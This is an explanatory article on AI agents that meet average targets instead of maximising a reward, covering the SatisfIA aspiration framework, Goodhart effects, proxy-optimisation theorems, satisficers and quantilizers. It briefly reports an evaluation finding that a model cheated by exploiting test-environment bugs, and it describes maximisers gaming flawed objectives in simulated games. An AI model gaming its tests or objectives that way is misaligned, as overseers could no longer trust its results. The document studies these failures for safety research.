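# Agents that meet several targets on average instead of maximising a reward

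## Policies, expected totals and what it means to maximise

An artificial agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Most of the theory of such agents assumes that each action earns a numerical reward and that a good agent makes its total reward as large as it can on average. In a smaller body of work, the user instead sets a range for one or more measured quantities, such as apples bought and money spent, and the agent only has to keep the average of each quantity inside its range. Many courses of action usually achieve this, so the agent can choose among them on other grounds. Researchers in AI safety want it to choose cautiously, because an agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective can produce extreme results that nobody intended. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) works out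 one version in detail as part of the SatisfIA research project, and much of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

### A shopping trip as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. Some states are terminal, meaning that the task ends when the agent reaches them.

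A small example is a household robot that goes out to buy apples, adapted from *Aspiration based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post from the SatisfIA project, with larger packs and added prices. In the morning the robot is at home and has three actions. It can walk to the market, which always gets it there in time. It can take the bus, which reaches the market in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the robot back without apples. Or it can stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of fifteen apples each and returns home. The end of the day is the terminal state. A pack costs 15 euros, and a bus ticket costs 5 euros even if the bus is late.

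"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on agents that learn from reward, treat this as a requirement that the modeller's description of the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the robot could run out of money, for example, the state would have to include how much it has left. The SatisfIA model also includes the time in the state, so "at home in the morning" and "at home in the evening" are different states, and the robot can never return to a state it has left. This allows the agent to calculate everything backwards from the end of the day.

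### Policies, rewards and the Bellman equation

A policy is a rule that gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. "Walk, then buy two packs" is a pure policy, meaning one with no randomness. "Take the bus, then toss a coin to choose between one pack and two" is also a policy.

The agent usually receives a reward after each step, and the sum of the rewards over the whole task is the return. For tasks that never end, theorists shrink later rewards by a discount factor to keep the sum finite. A shopping trip ends, so a plain sum is enough. The same policy can bring different returns on different days because of chance, so we describe a policy by its expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the rewards from that state onwards.

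Listing every way the day can go soon becomes hopeless. The Bellman equation avoids it by tying the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow. In the notation of the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, slightly simplified and without discounting, it reads

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+V^\pi(s')\bigr].$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$, and $r$ is the expected reward for that transition. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible actions and next states.

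If each apple is worth one unit of reward, we can calculate the value of the policy with the bus and the coin by working backwards. From the market, the robot brings home 15 or 30 apples with equal probability, so the value of being at the market is ½ · 15 + ½ · 30 = 22.5. One step earlier, the bus gets the robot to the market with probability 2/3, and otherwise the day ends with no apples. The value of the morning is therefore 2/3 · 22.5 + 1/3 · 0 = 15 apples.

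A maximiser uses the Bellman equation above, but in each state it takes the largest of the actions' values instead of their average. At the market, buying two packs is worth more than buying one, so the market is now worth 30. Walking is then worth 30, taking the bus 2/3 · 30 = 20, and staying at home 0, so the maximiser walks and buys two packs.

In general, a maximiser is an agent whose decision algorithm searches for the action or policy with the highest expected value of some objective, and carries it out. The definition has to mention the search because a definition based only on behaviour would count every agent, and even every inanimate object, as a maximiser. Whatever a machine does, an observer can afterwards write down a function that scores 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for everything else, and the machine will have maximised that function.

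### From reward to evaluation metrics

Sutton and Barto use the term "reward hypothesis" for the claim that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. They also point out that this number must be chosen carefully, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game.

Dima and colleagues keep the Markov decision process but replace its reward with one or more evaluation metrics, which are measured quantities relevant to the task. The change in a metric during one step is the Delta, and the sum of the Deltas over the whole task is the Total. For the stock of apples, the Delta is positive when the robot takes a pack off the shelf and negative when it drops an apple on the way home. The Delta replaces the reward and the Total replaces the return, and the Bellman equation holds for several metrics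 just as it does for one. With apples and euros as the two metrics, the policy with the bus and the coin has an expected Total of 15 apples and 5 + 2/3 · 22.5 = 20 euros.

This approach drops the assumption that more is better. The SatisfIA post gives the global mean temperature and a client's body mass as examples of metrics, and nobody would want either as high as possible. A metric therefore defines a task only when combined with an aspiration, which is a value that the expected Total must equal, or an interval or larger set in which it must lie.

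The household in the post eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep about 5 in reserve. If $x$ apples are left on shopping day, the robot should buy 21 + (5 − $x$), or 21 when the reserve is intact. Telling the robot to buy "as many apples as possible" is a poor version of this instruction. The robot would then buy two packs every time, and at a market with a thousand packs it would keep buying until the money or the apples ran out, because the objective has no term for money.

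Adding such a term does not steer the robot towards 21 apples. Suppose the reward is the number of apples minus $w$ times the number of euros spent. Apples cost a euro each, so for a robot on foot every apple adds $1 - w$ to the reward. If $w$ is below 1, the robot buys everything it can, and if $w$ is above 1, it stays at home. If $w$ is 1, staying at home, buying one pack and buying two are equally good.

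The instruction "about 21 apples for at most 25 euros" requires no exchange rate between apples and euros. If "about" means give or take two, the expected number of apples must lie between 19 and 23, and the expected spending must not exceed 25 euros. All policies that meet both conditions are equally acceptable.

The conditions can also depend on each other. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any combination, for at most one euro each. The shape of the set then encodes the trade-off between oranges and apples, and the agent never has to combine fruit and money into a single score.

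All of this concerns only averages, so an expected spending of at most 25 euros allows single trips that cost 30. The post argues that this is fine for a weekly errand as long as the Total does not vary too much, because the deviations even out over many weeks, assuming the apples can be stored. The argument is much weaker for a task that happens once.

A user who cares about the cost of each single trip can add a metric that equals 1 if the trip costs more than 25 euros and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this metric is the probability of overspending, and Dima and colleagues note that aspirations can bound probabilities in this way. In the example, ruling out overspending entirely would rule out buying two packs, which would make an average of 21 apples impossible.

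### Mixing policies, and the shape of what is possible

With two metrics, each policy is a point on a graph, with expected apples on the horizontal axis and expected euros on the vertical axis. The shopping trip has five pure policies.

| Policy | Expected apples | Expected euros |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk, one pack | 15 | 15 |
| Walk, two packs | 30 | 30 |
| Bus, one pack | 10 | 15 |
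| Bus, two packs | 20 | 25 |

The aspiration is a rectangle on the same sheet, running from 19 to 23 apples and from 0 to 25 euros. Of the five points, only the bus with two packs lies in it, on the upper edge. Its 20 apples are an average over trips that each bring home either 30 apples or none.

Randomising between policies opens up the space between the points. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, define a mixed policy as one that draws a single policy at random before the first action and then follows it to the end. Say the robot rolls a die each morning, and with probability 0.6 it walks and buys one pack, and with probability 0.4 it walks and buys two. Over a thousand weeks about 600 trips bring 15 apples and about 400 bring 30, so the average is 0.6 · 15 + 0.4 · 30 = 21 apples. The same sum gives 21 euros. Nothing in this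 depends on the details of the trip. Once the draw has happened the robot simply carries out the chosen policy, with that policy's expected Total, so the overall expectation is the average of the two Totals, weighted by the probabilities of the draw:

$$V^{\text{mix}} = p\,V^{\pi_1} + (1-p)\,V^{\pi_2}.$$

On the graph paper, the mixture lies on the straight line between the two points, and $p$ determines how far along. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) states the rule for any expected quantity, including cost. The rule does not apply to the spread. Staying at home with probability 0.3 and walking for two packs with probability 0.7 also averages 21 apples and 21 euros, but the standard deviation is almost 14 apples, compared with a little over 7 for the mixture of one pack and two. Both mixtures meet the aspiration, but most households would prefer the one with the smaller spread.

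A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them all. If the points were nails in a board, a rubber band stretched around them would enclose their convex hull. The convex hull of the five shopping policies is a quadrilateral with corners at "stay at home", "walk, two packs" and the two bus policies. "Walk, one pack" lies on the edge between "stay at home" and "walk, two packs".

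The scheme of Dima and colleagues also requires aspirations to be convex, which is sensible because policies can be mixed. If a user accepted an average of 0 apples or an average of 30 but nothing in between, a coin toss between two acceptable policies could give an average of 15, which the user would not accept.

Tossing fresh coins along the way changes the result, so a cleverer policy might seem able to reach a point outside the band. If the robot tosses one coin in the morning to choose between "walk, two packs" and "bus, one pack", it averages ½ · 30 + ½ · 10 = 20 apples. If it tosses once for the way there and again at the market, the market is worth 22.5, and the average is ½ · 22.5 + ½ · 15 = 18.75.

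However, the single toss has an equivalent that doesn't require the robot to remember the morning's toss. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) notes that one ordinary policy can always replace a mixture. Under the single toss, the robot is at the market on five days out of six, and on three of those five it is there to buy two packs. So it can toss a fair coin at home and then, at the market, buy two packs with probability 3/5. The market's value is now 24, and the average is ½ · 24 + ½ · 16 = 20, as before.

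Dima and colleagues prove that the set of expected Totals that policies can achieve, with or without memory, is exactly the convex hull of the Totals of the pure policies. They first replace any policy that uses memory with a memoryless one that takes each action in each state as often on average as the original, and so has the same expected Total. A convex set with finitely many corners is the hull of those corners. At each corner, some weighted sum of the metrics reaches its maximum, and a pure policy can always attain that maximum.

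The rectangle and the quadrilateral overlap, so the household's instruction is feasible. The overlap is only partial, since no policy delivers 21 apples for 5 euros. The proof also shows that an agent that maximises a weighted sum of apples and euros ends up at a corner of the quadrilateral, or on an edge if there is a tie. The point at 21 apples and 23 euros lies in the interior, where no such sum has its maximum, but the household can set it directly as an aspiration.

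## A shopper that maximises an estimated utility

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of apples and euros relies on someone to choose the right weights. A very capable, general-purpose agent of this kind would need a utility function, which gives every possible course of events a number for how good it is, and that number would have to reflect everything people care about. The SatisfIA team began its work because it doubts that anyone can specify such a function.

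The team questions whether a safe function exists, because philosophers dispute whether there are universal moral truths for it to capture and humanity has a poor record of agreeing on common values. Even if one does exist, someone would have to turn it into a formula that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time. If that formula is very complicated, it may be impossible to verify that the agent follows it. The team therefore adopts the working hypothesis that no such agent should maximise any function of the state or history of the world, and asks readers to accept this for the sake of argument.

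In July 2024 the team published two toy models that help show when an imperfect utility function might still be good enough.

### Misjudging what the household values

In the first model, a shopper divides a fixed budget $B$ among several goods. If it buys the amount $x_j$ of good $j$, the household's utility is

$$u(x)=\sum_j c_j\log x_j,$$

where the weight $c_j$ measures how much the household values that good. More is always better here, but with diminishing returns, because each doubling of an amount adds the same utility. As the amount of any valued good approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

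Let $f_j$ be the share of the budget $B$ that goes to good $j$. At price $p_j$, the shopper then gets $x_j=f_jB/p_j$ units. The budget and the prices only add a constant to the utility, so the shopper only needs to choose the shares that maximise $\sum_j c_j\log f_j$. Spending more on good $j$ adds utility at a rate of $c_j/(f_jB)$ per euro. At the best division this rate is the same for every good, since otherwise the shopper could gain by moving money from one good to another. The ideal shares are therefore proportional to the weights, so $f_j=c_j/C$, where $C$ is the sum of the weights.

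The shopper only has estimates $\hat c_j$ of the weights, with sum $\hat C$. If it maximises the estimated utility, it spends the share $\hat c_j/\hat C$ on each good, and the household loses

$$L=C\sum_j\frac{c_j}{C}\log\frac{c_j/C}{\hat c_j/\hat C}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. Doubling every estimate doesn't change the divergence, because the proportions stay the same.

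The team's example has two goods, A and B, with true weights 3 and 6. The shopper estimates the weights as 0.2 and 1.2, so it spends 1/7 of the budget on A and 6/7 on B instead of 1/3 and 2/3. The loss is 3 log(7/3) + 6 log(7/9), or about 1.03. The household would do equally badly if it lost 11 per cent of the budget and divided the rest perfectly.

That loss is modest, given that the shopper overrates B threefold relative to A. The loss is much larger when the shopper spends almost nothing on one good. If it spends a thousandth of the budget on A, the loss is about 15, equivalent to losing 81 per cent of the budget. If it spends nothing on A, the loss is infinite.

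### When a higher estimate means a worse purchase

A shopper with wrong estimates does worse than one with perfect knowledge, but this is no argument against maximising, because the estimates may still be the best guide available. The case against maximising is stronger if there is a Goodhart effect, where beyond some point a higher score on the estimated objective goes with a worse true result. The effect is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Current AI systems also sometimes get high scores in unintended ways. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

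To look for the effect in the shopping model, the SatisfIA team simulated many households with random weights. The logarithm of each weight followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $\eta$, so a larger $\eta$ made the goods more unequal in value. The program then multiplied each weight by a random error, whose logarithm had standard deviation $\sigma$. It divided the budget in about a thousand random ways and ranked the results by true utility and by estimated utility.

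With $\sigma=1$, a typical estimate is off by a factor of almost 3, and the team found no Goodhart effect. Average true utility kept rising with estimated rank, from about −50 at the 200th place from the bottom to about −37 at the top. With $\sigma=3$, a typical estimate is off by a factor of 20. Average true utility then rose up to about the 950th place and fell sharply over the last 50, so a shopper that always took the option at the 95th percentile would have done better than one that always took the top option. This is probably because, with such large errors, the estimate for one good is often far larger than the others, and the top-ranked divisions allocate almost everything to that good.

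These are averages over many households and many sets of estimates. For one household with one set of wrong estimates, true utility usually does not rise steadily with estimated utility, even when $\sigma$ is small.

The Goodhart effect was stronger with fewer goods and with goods of similar value. The average loss from maximising, by contrast, grows with the number of goods and with their inequality. The team approximates it as $\tfrac12 k\sigma^2e^{\eta^2/2}$ for $k$ goods. A large loss can therefore occur without a Goodhart effect. The team suspects that the number of goods matters partly because of how the test works. With many goods, most random divisions are mediocre, and few of the thousand come close to the optimum of either utility function. A real maximiser would calculate the estimated optimum directly and could end up well outside the range that the simulation tested.

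The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If it follows a power law, under which extreme errors are much more common, the correlation can become negative. Even a measure with a 0.99 correlation to the goal can then be a harmful guide for choosing within the top 14 per cent.

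### Guessing a utility function from rankings

The shopper knows that utility is a sum of logarithms and is unsure only of the weights. In the team's second model, the agent learns only from a ranking of examples, much as developers train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better. A state of the world consists of five quantities, each between −1 and 1. True utility is a random polynomial, with each quantity raised to at most the third power, multiplied by a factor that is zero at the edges of the range. A simulated person ranks 20 random states, with small errors, and the agent looks for the polynomial with the smallest coefficients that reproduces the ranking.

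Such a polynomial has 4⁵ = 1,024 coefficients, so 20 ranked examples are far too few to determine them. The team ran the simulation 100 times and each time compared the estimated and true rankings of 1,000 new states. The state with the highest estimate was truly in the top tenth in about a quarter of the runs and in the bottom fifth in about another quarter.

The team concludes that the maximiser lands in the worst fifth of states more often than a random choice would. The evidence for this is thin, because random choices would land there about 20 times in 100 runs, give or take 4, so the maximiser's count of about 25 could easily be luck. The maximiser is clearly better than chance at finding the best tenth, which a random choice would hit only 10 times. But its favourite state was in the better half in only about half the runs, which is no better than chance. A user who needs to avoid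 a bad outcome gains little from such an estimate.

### Leaving something out altogether

In both models the agent knows which quantities matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent whose objective omits some of them. Each state of the world in their model has $L$ attributes, and human utility rises with each one. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent's objective, called the proxy, includes fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each one it includes. The agent can move the world to any state that the resources allow, and it keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

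If the world converges to a final state under this process, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the world could not yet have reached its final state.

One example is a system that recommends content online. Total utility is the sum of advertising income, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers include only income and engagement in the proxy. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy. True utility falls because the proxy is highest in a different state. If no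 attribute can be below zero, true utility is highest with 5 of each attribute, a total of 20. The proxy is highest with about 7.1 each of income and engagement and none of the other two, which gives a true utility of about 14.1.

In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any such proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that, for every level of utility $u$, the states that are affordable and at least as good as $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, compactness means that a change in any direction, if it goes far enough, must make the world either unaffordable or worse than $u$. It ensures that one of the affordable states at least as good as $u$ has the highest proxy value among them. From that state, the agent can still raise the proxy by sacrificing some of the omitted attribute, so further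 optimisation takes it to a state worse than $u$. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it some proxy can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak in one respect, because the theorem leaves open whether attributes can fall far enough. In his example, the world contains happiness and beauty, true utility is their sum, and the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising the proxy leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started with 2 of each.

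Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. For example, if an S-shaped curve squeezes the sum of happiness and beauty into the range from 0 to 1, all states keep their order and the proxy leads to the same bad state, but compactness fails. The shopper's infinite loss from a forgotten good likewise comes from the logarithm, and the loss would be finite if there were a limit to how bad going without apples could be.

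Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has some omitted attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy never leads to the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and any state in which it falls to that minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance already contains most of this conclusion, so the argument depends on whether the condition holds in a given case. It would hold for the apple-buying robot of the previous section, whose objective omits money, if the household would rather have no apples than no money.

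Neth concludes that decision theory faces a dilemma, because the true utility function is too complicated to use and simpler ones fail in the long run. His results don't show how soon the simpler ones fail, and they concern agents that always want more of something. A robot that needs 21 apples has no use for the resources it could free by neglecting other things, but its target doesn't make it look after those things either.

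### An agent that allows for its own errors

So far the agent has treated its estimates as correct. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus an error that averages zero. The estimate for an action picked in advance is then right on average, but the highest estimate is too high on average, because choosing the highest favours actions whose errors are positive. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse.

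A Bayesian agent can correct for errors in its estimates. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the true values and the errors, and uses each estimate as evidence about the true value. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, includes an example in which some estimates are much noisier than others. A moderately high estimate suggests a high true value, but a very high one usually means a large error, so the expected true value falls back towards the average. The agent therefore prefers a moderately high estimate to a very high one, but it is still maximising the corrected value. If its prior is correct, there can be no Goodhart effect with respect to this value, because the actions to which it assigns a given expected utility have that utility on average.

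In the shopping model, the Bayesian shopper corrects for errors in its estimates by dividing its budget in proportion to $\hat c_j^{\,w}$, where $w=\eta^2/(\eta^2+\sigma^2)$. Less reliable estimates mean a smaller $w$ and more equal shares. With $\eta=\sigma=1$ and the estimates 0.2 and 1.2, the shares are 29 and 71 per cent, and the loss drops from 1.03 to 0.04. If the shopper wrongly believes that $\sigma$ is 3, the shares are 46 and 54 per cent and the loss is 0.28. The SatisfIA team likewise expects that the effect can return if the agent is wrong about $\eta$ and $\sigma$.

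The reply is therefore only as good as the prior. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski doubts that a designer can write down a good enough prior, because the world is far more complicated than the agent's model of it. Experience can correct errors that recur, but a maximiser seeks out extreme options, and it has seen few examples of those. Spreading probability over many candidate utility functions does not help enough either. If the true one has a probability below one half, the agent may sacrifice it completely for the others. One reader objected that this worst case assumes utility is roughly proportional to resources. The logarithmic shopper supports this objection, because it buys some of every good it thinks the household might value.

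Demski suspects that even a careful account of uncertainty justifies only limited optimisation. He sees promise in quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a related formal result. A sufficiently capable maximiser causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. However, an agent with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the present state of the world even with a poor proxy.

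Developers need to stop before the breaking point, but Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that they cannot locate it in advance. In the shopping simulation it was near the 950th place out of a thousand, but the SatisfIA team could find it only because they had written the household's true utility function themselves.

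## Satisficers and quantilizers

An agent that cannot find the breaking point in advance can still settle for less than the maximum. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces this idea to a 1947 book on administration by the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Simon gave it a mathematical form in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955).

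### Simon's satisficing

Simon wanted a realistic theory of human choice. Economists of his day assumed that a person can put a definite value on every possible outcome, knows which outcomes each option can lead to and how likely they are, and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex, so he looked for rules that need less knowledge and computation.

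His simplest rule divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might count any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. The person then takes the first option they find whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. A seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next.

The rule can greatly reduce computation. Simon tried it on two chess positions from the middle of a game, where eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences. He looked only for a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies, so he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each case.

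The rule also works when a person cares about several things that have no common scale, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. Simon complained that "the classical theory does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples", and he set a separate threshold for each quantity. The household's instruction also sets separate targets for apples and euros, but only for their averages. Simon's rule is stricter because every possible outcome must pass, so it would reject the bus with two packs, where the robot sometimes comes back with nothing.

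There may be no satisfactory option, or more than one. Simon therefore lets the threshold, which he calls the aspiration level, change with experience. It rises when people easily find satisfactory options and falls when they struggle to. A persistent person will search for new options before lowering the level. The surroundings therefore matter as much as the person's abilities, and Simon's 1956 sequel is about those surroundings. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory.

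### What a threshold leaves open

In AI safety, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose value reaches a threshold. This definition does not determine which of these options the agent will choose. If the shopping robot needs an expected 15 apples, three of its five plans pass: walking for one pack, walking for two, and taking the bus for two. The maximiser also walks for two packs.

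Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option only helps if we know the order of the search. Buyers determine the order in a house sale, but Simon admits that no theory predicts it for chess. A computer program that examines the most promising options first may well begin with the maximum. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that a satisficer may have reason to turn itself into a maximiser.

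An agent that takes the first offer above a threshold can still be a maximiser. Simon shows in an appendix that a seller who knows how likely each offer is can calculate the best acceptance price for each day, which equals the expected proceeds from waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. On the third day the seller accepts any offer and gets $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse offers below $15,000. This makes waiting until the second day worth ½ · 17,500 + ½ · 15,000 = $16,250, which is the best acceptance price for the first day.

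### Drawing from the better part of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule in 2015 that does specify how to choose among good options. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, the probability of each action under some behaviour the designer trusts. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and draws an action at random from what remains. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them.

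Suppose the robot has a record of how members of the household do their shopping, and ranks the plans by expected apples.

| Plan | Expected apples | Household | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, two packs | 30 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Bus, two packs | 20 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Walk, one pack | 15 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Bus, one pack | 10 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Stay at home | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
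| Average | | 15.5 | 19.5 | 25 |

With $q=0.5$, the two best plans make up 25 of the top 50 percentage points, and walking for one pack makes up the other 25. Dividing each plan's share by 0.5 gives its probability. With $q=1$ the robot imitates the household, and with $q=0.1$ it always walks for two packs, as a maximiser would.

The robot only does things that the household sometimes does, so at a market with a thousand packs, it would not buy them all unless someone in the household had done so. But the quantilizer still treats more apples as better. The average of 19.5 happens to fall inside the household's range of 19 to 23, and the robot would overshoot it with a smaller $q$.

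MIRI also considers the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since this is an effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer can avoid this if handing the task to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) nevertheless includes quantilizers among the agents it analyses.

### The bound on expected cost

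The main attraction of a quantilizer is a theorem that bounds harms nobody thought to include in the objective. If each action $a$ causes an unknown amount of harm $c(a)\ge 0$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution.

The proof takes two lines. Every action above the cut-off gets the probability $D(a)/q$, the action at the cut-off gets at most that much, and all others get zero. So $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action, and therefore

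$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The first step multiplies an inequality by $c(a)$, which is valid only because the cost is never negative. Neither the agent nor the user has to know anything else about the cost of particular actions.

Suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely actions, ten of which are damaging and have a cost of 1, while the rest have a cost of 0. The base cost is 0.01. With $q=0.1$, the quantilizer draws from the 100 highest-ranked actions. In the worst case, all ten damaging actions are among them, and the expected cost is 10/100 = 0.1, which equals the bound. If the damaging actions are spread evenly over the ranking, the expected cost stays at 0.01. A maximiser always takes the top action, so its cost is 1 if that action is damaging.

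Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee to someone who knows only the average cost of the base distribution. If a rule makes some action 50 times as likely as it is under $D$, the entire cost might lie in that action, which would make the expected cost 50 times the base cost. So anyone who wants to limit the increase to a factor of $1/q$ must give each action $a$ a probability of at most $D(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the most estimated value under these caps by starting from the top of the ranking and giving each action its maximum probability until the total reaches 1.

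The choice of $q$ trades estimated value against possible harm. If the base distribution spreads estimated value evenly between 0 and 1, the quantilizer gets $1-q/2$ on average. If the base distribution also has an expected harm of $k$, the quantilizer can guarantee a true value of at least $1-q/2-k/q$. For $k=0.01$ the best choice is $q=\sqrt{2k}$, or about 0.14, which guarantees 0.86. Imitating the base distribution guarantees only 0.49. With $q=0.01$ the guarantee falls slightly below zero, because the possible harm grows faster than the estimated value as $q$ shrinks.

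This calculation requires $k$, which users seldom know. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, presents the adjustable fraction $q$ as an advantage, since users can match it to their tolerance for risk. *Embedded Agency* treats it as a danger, because each reduction in $q$ seems to improve performance while adding risk, and a user may keep lowering it until the system fails, possibly without warning.

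### Hidden benefits, and a test on three games

The theorem fails if unforeseen effects can be good as well as bad. For example, if one of two equally common actions has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other has a hidden harm of 1,000, the base distribution looks harmless because these effects cancel out. But if the harmful action has the higher estimated value, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ always takes it.

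*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which strategy gives the best guarantee under different assumptions about hidden effects. If these effects can be arbitrarily bad but only slightly good, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If the harm is bounded but the benefit is not, either maximising or imitating is better, depending on the bound and the base cost. If neither is bounded, only exact imitation offers any guarantee.

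*When to use quantilization*, a forum post with the same argument, treats the case without limits as the realistic one for fully general, autonomous tasks, because even ordinary actions can have far-reaching consequences. A quantilizer might still suit a narrower task if doing somewhat better than a human is enough, the human's objective and example together cover everything important, and the quantilizer does not make large unforeseen benefits rarer.

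Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games with flawed objectives. In one, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but its objective rewards being far to the right, so a maximiser parks on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot should stay up and move forward, but its objective rewards leaning forward, so a maximiser falls over. In the third, a pinball game, a maximiser traps the ball between two bumpers and scores indefinitely. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human games.

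The quantilizers beat the maximiser on the true objective in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at $q=0.01$; in the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. This is weak support for the theory, which guarantees a result only for pinball, where the hidden effect is always a penalty. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample of the base distribution and imitates it imperfectly, so its performance can fall short of the guarantee.

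### Finding a base distribution

Every guarantee above depends on a base distribution with a low average cost, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution would come from. The usual suggestion is human behaviour, but a very accurate model of one person in one situation would predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose from. If the predictions are more spread out, some of that spread may come from the model's errors rather than from what people do.

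The distribution must also stay the same when people start to use the ranking. A discussion below *When to use quantilization* considers a school that picks a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some level on a test. This works if only a limited share of high scores comes from teaching to the test. If every teacher responds by exploiting the test as far as possible, the school can no longer rely on that limit.

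Drawing from a quantilizer is easier than finding a base distribution for it. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simple way to approximate one by drawing $N$ actions from the base distribution and taking the best. The agent can choose an action $a$ only if it is among the $N$ draws, which has probability at most $N$ times $D(a)$. This gives a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's, with an expected cost of at most $N$ times the base cost.

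The commenter also compares quantilizers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. This method usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. The penalty limits the average change in behaviour, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. The difference matters for rare disasters. Suppose a policy takes a one-in-a-million action a tenth of the time and otherwise follows the base distribution. Its divergence is about 1.06, less than half the 2.30 of a quantilizer with $q=0.1$. Yet it takes the rare action 100,000 times as often as before, while the quantilizer would take it at most ten times as often.

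In a discussion published by Forethought about AI systems that avoid risk, one participant says that training a model to be a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Tasks with many steps

So far the agent has made a single choice. Jobst Heitzig, a founder of the SatisfIA project, objects that random choice among good options may be impossible to compute when a task has many steps. Ten possible actions at each of ten steps already give ten billion sequences of actions. There are even more policies, because a policy also specifies what to do after each chance event, so an agent cannot rank them all.

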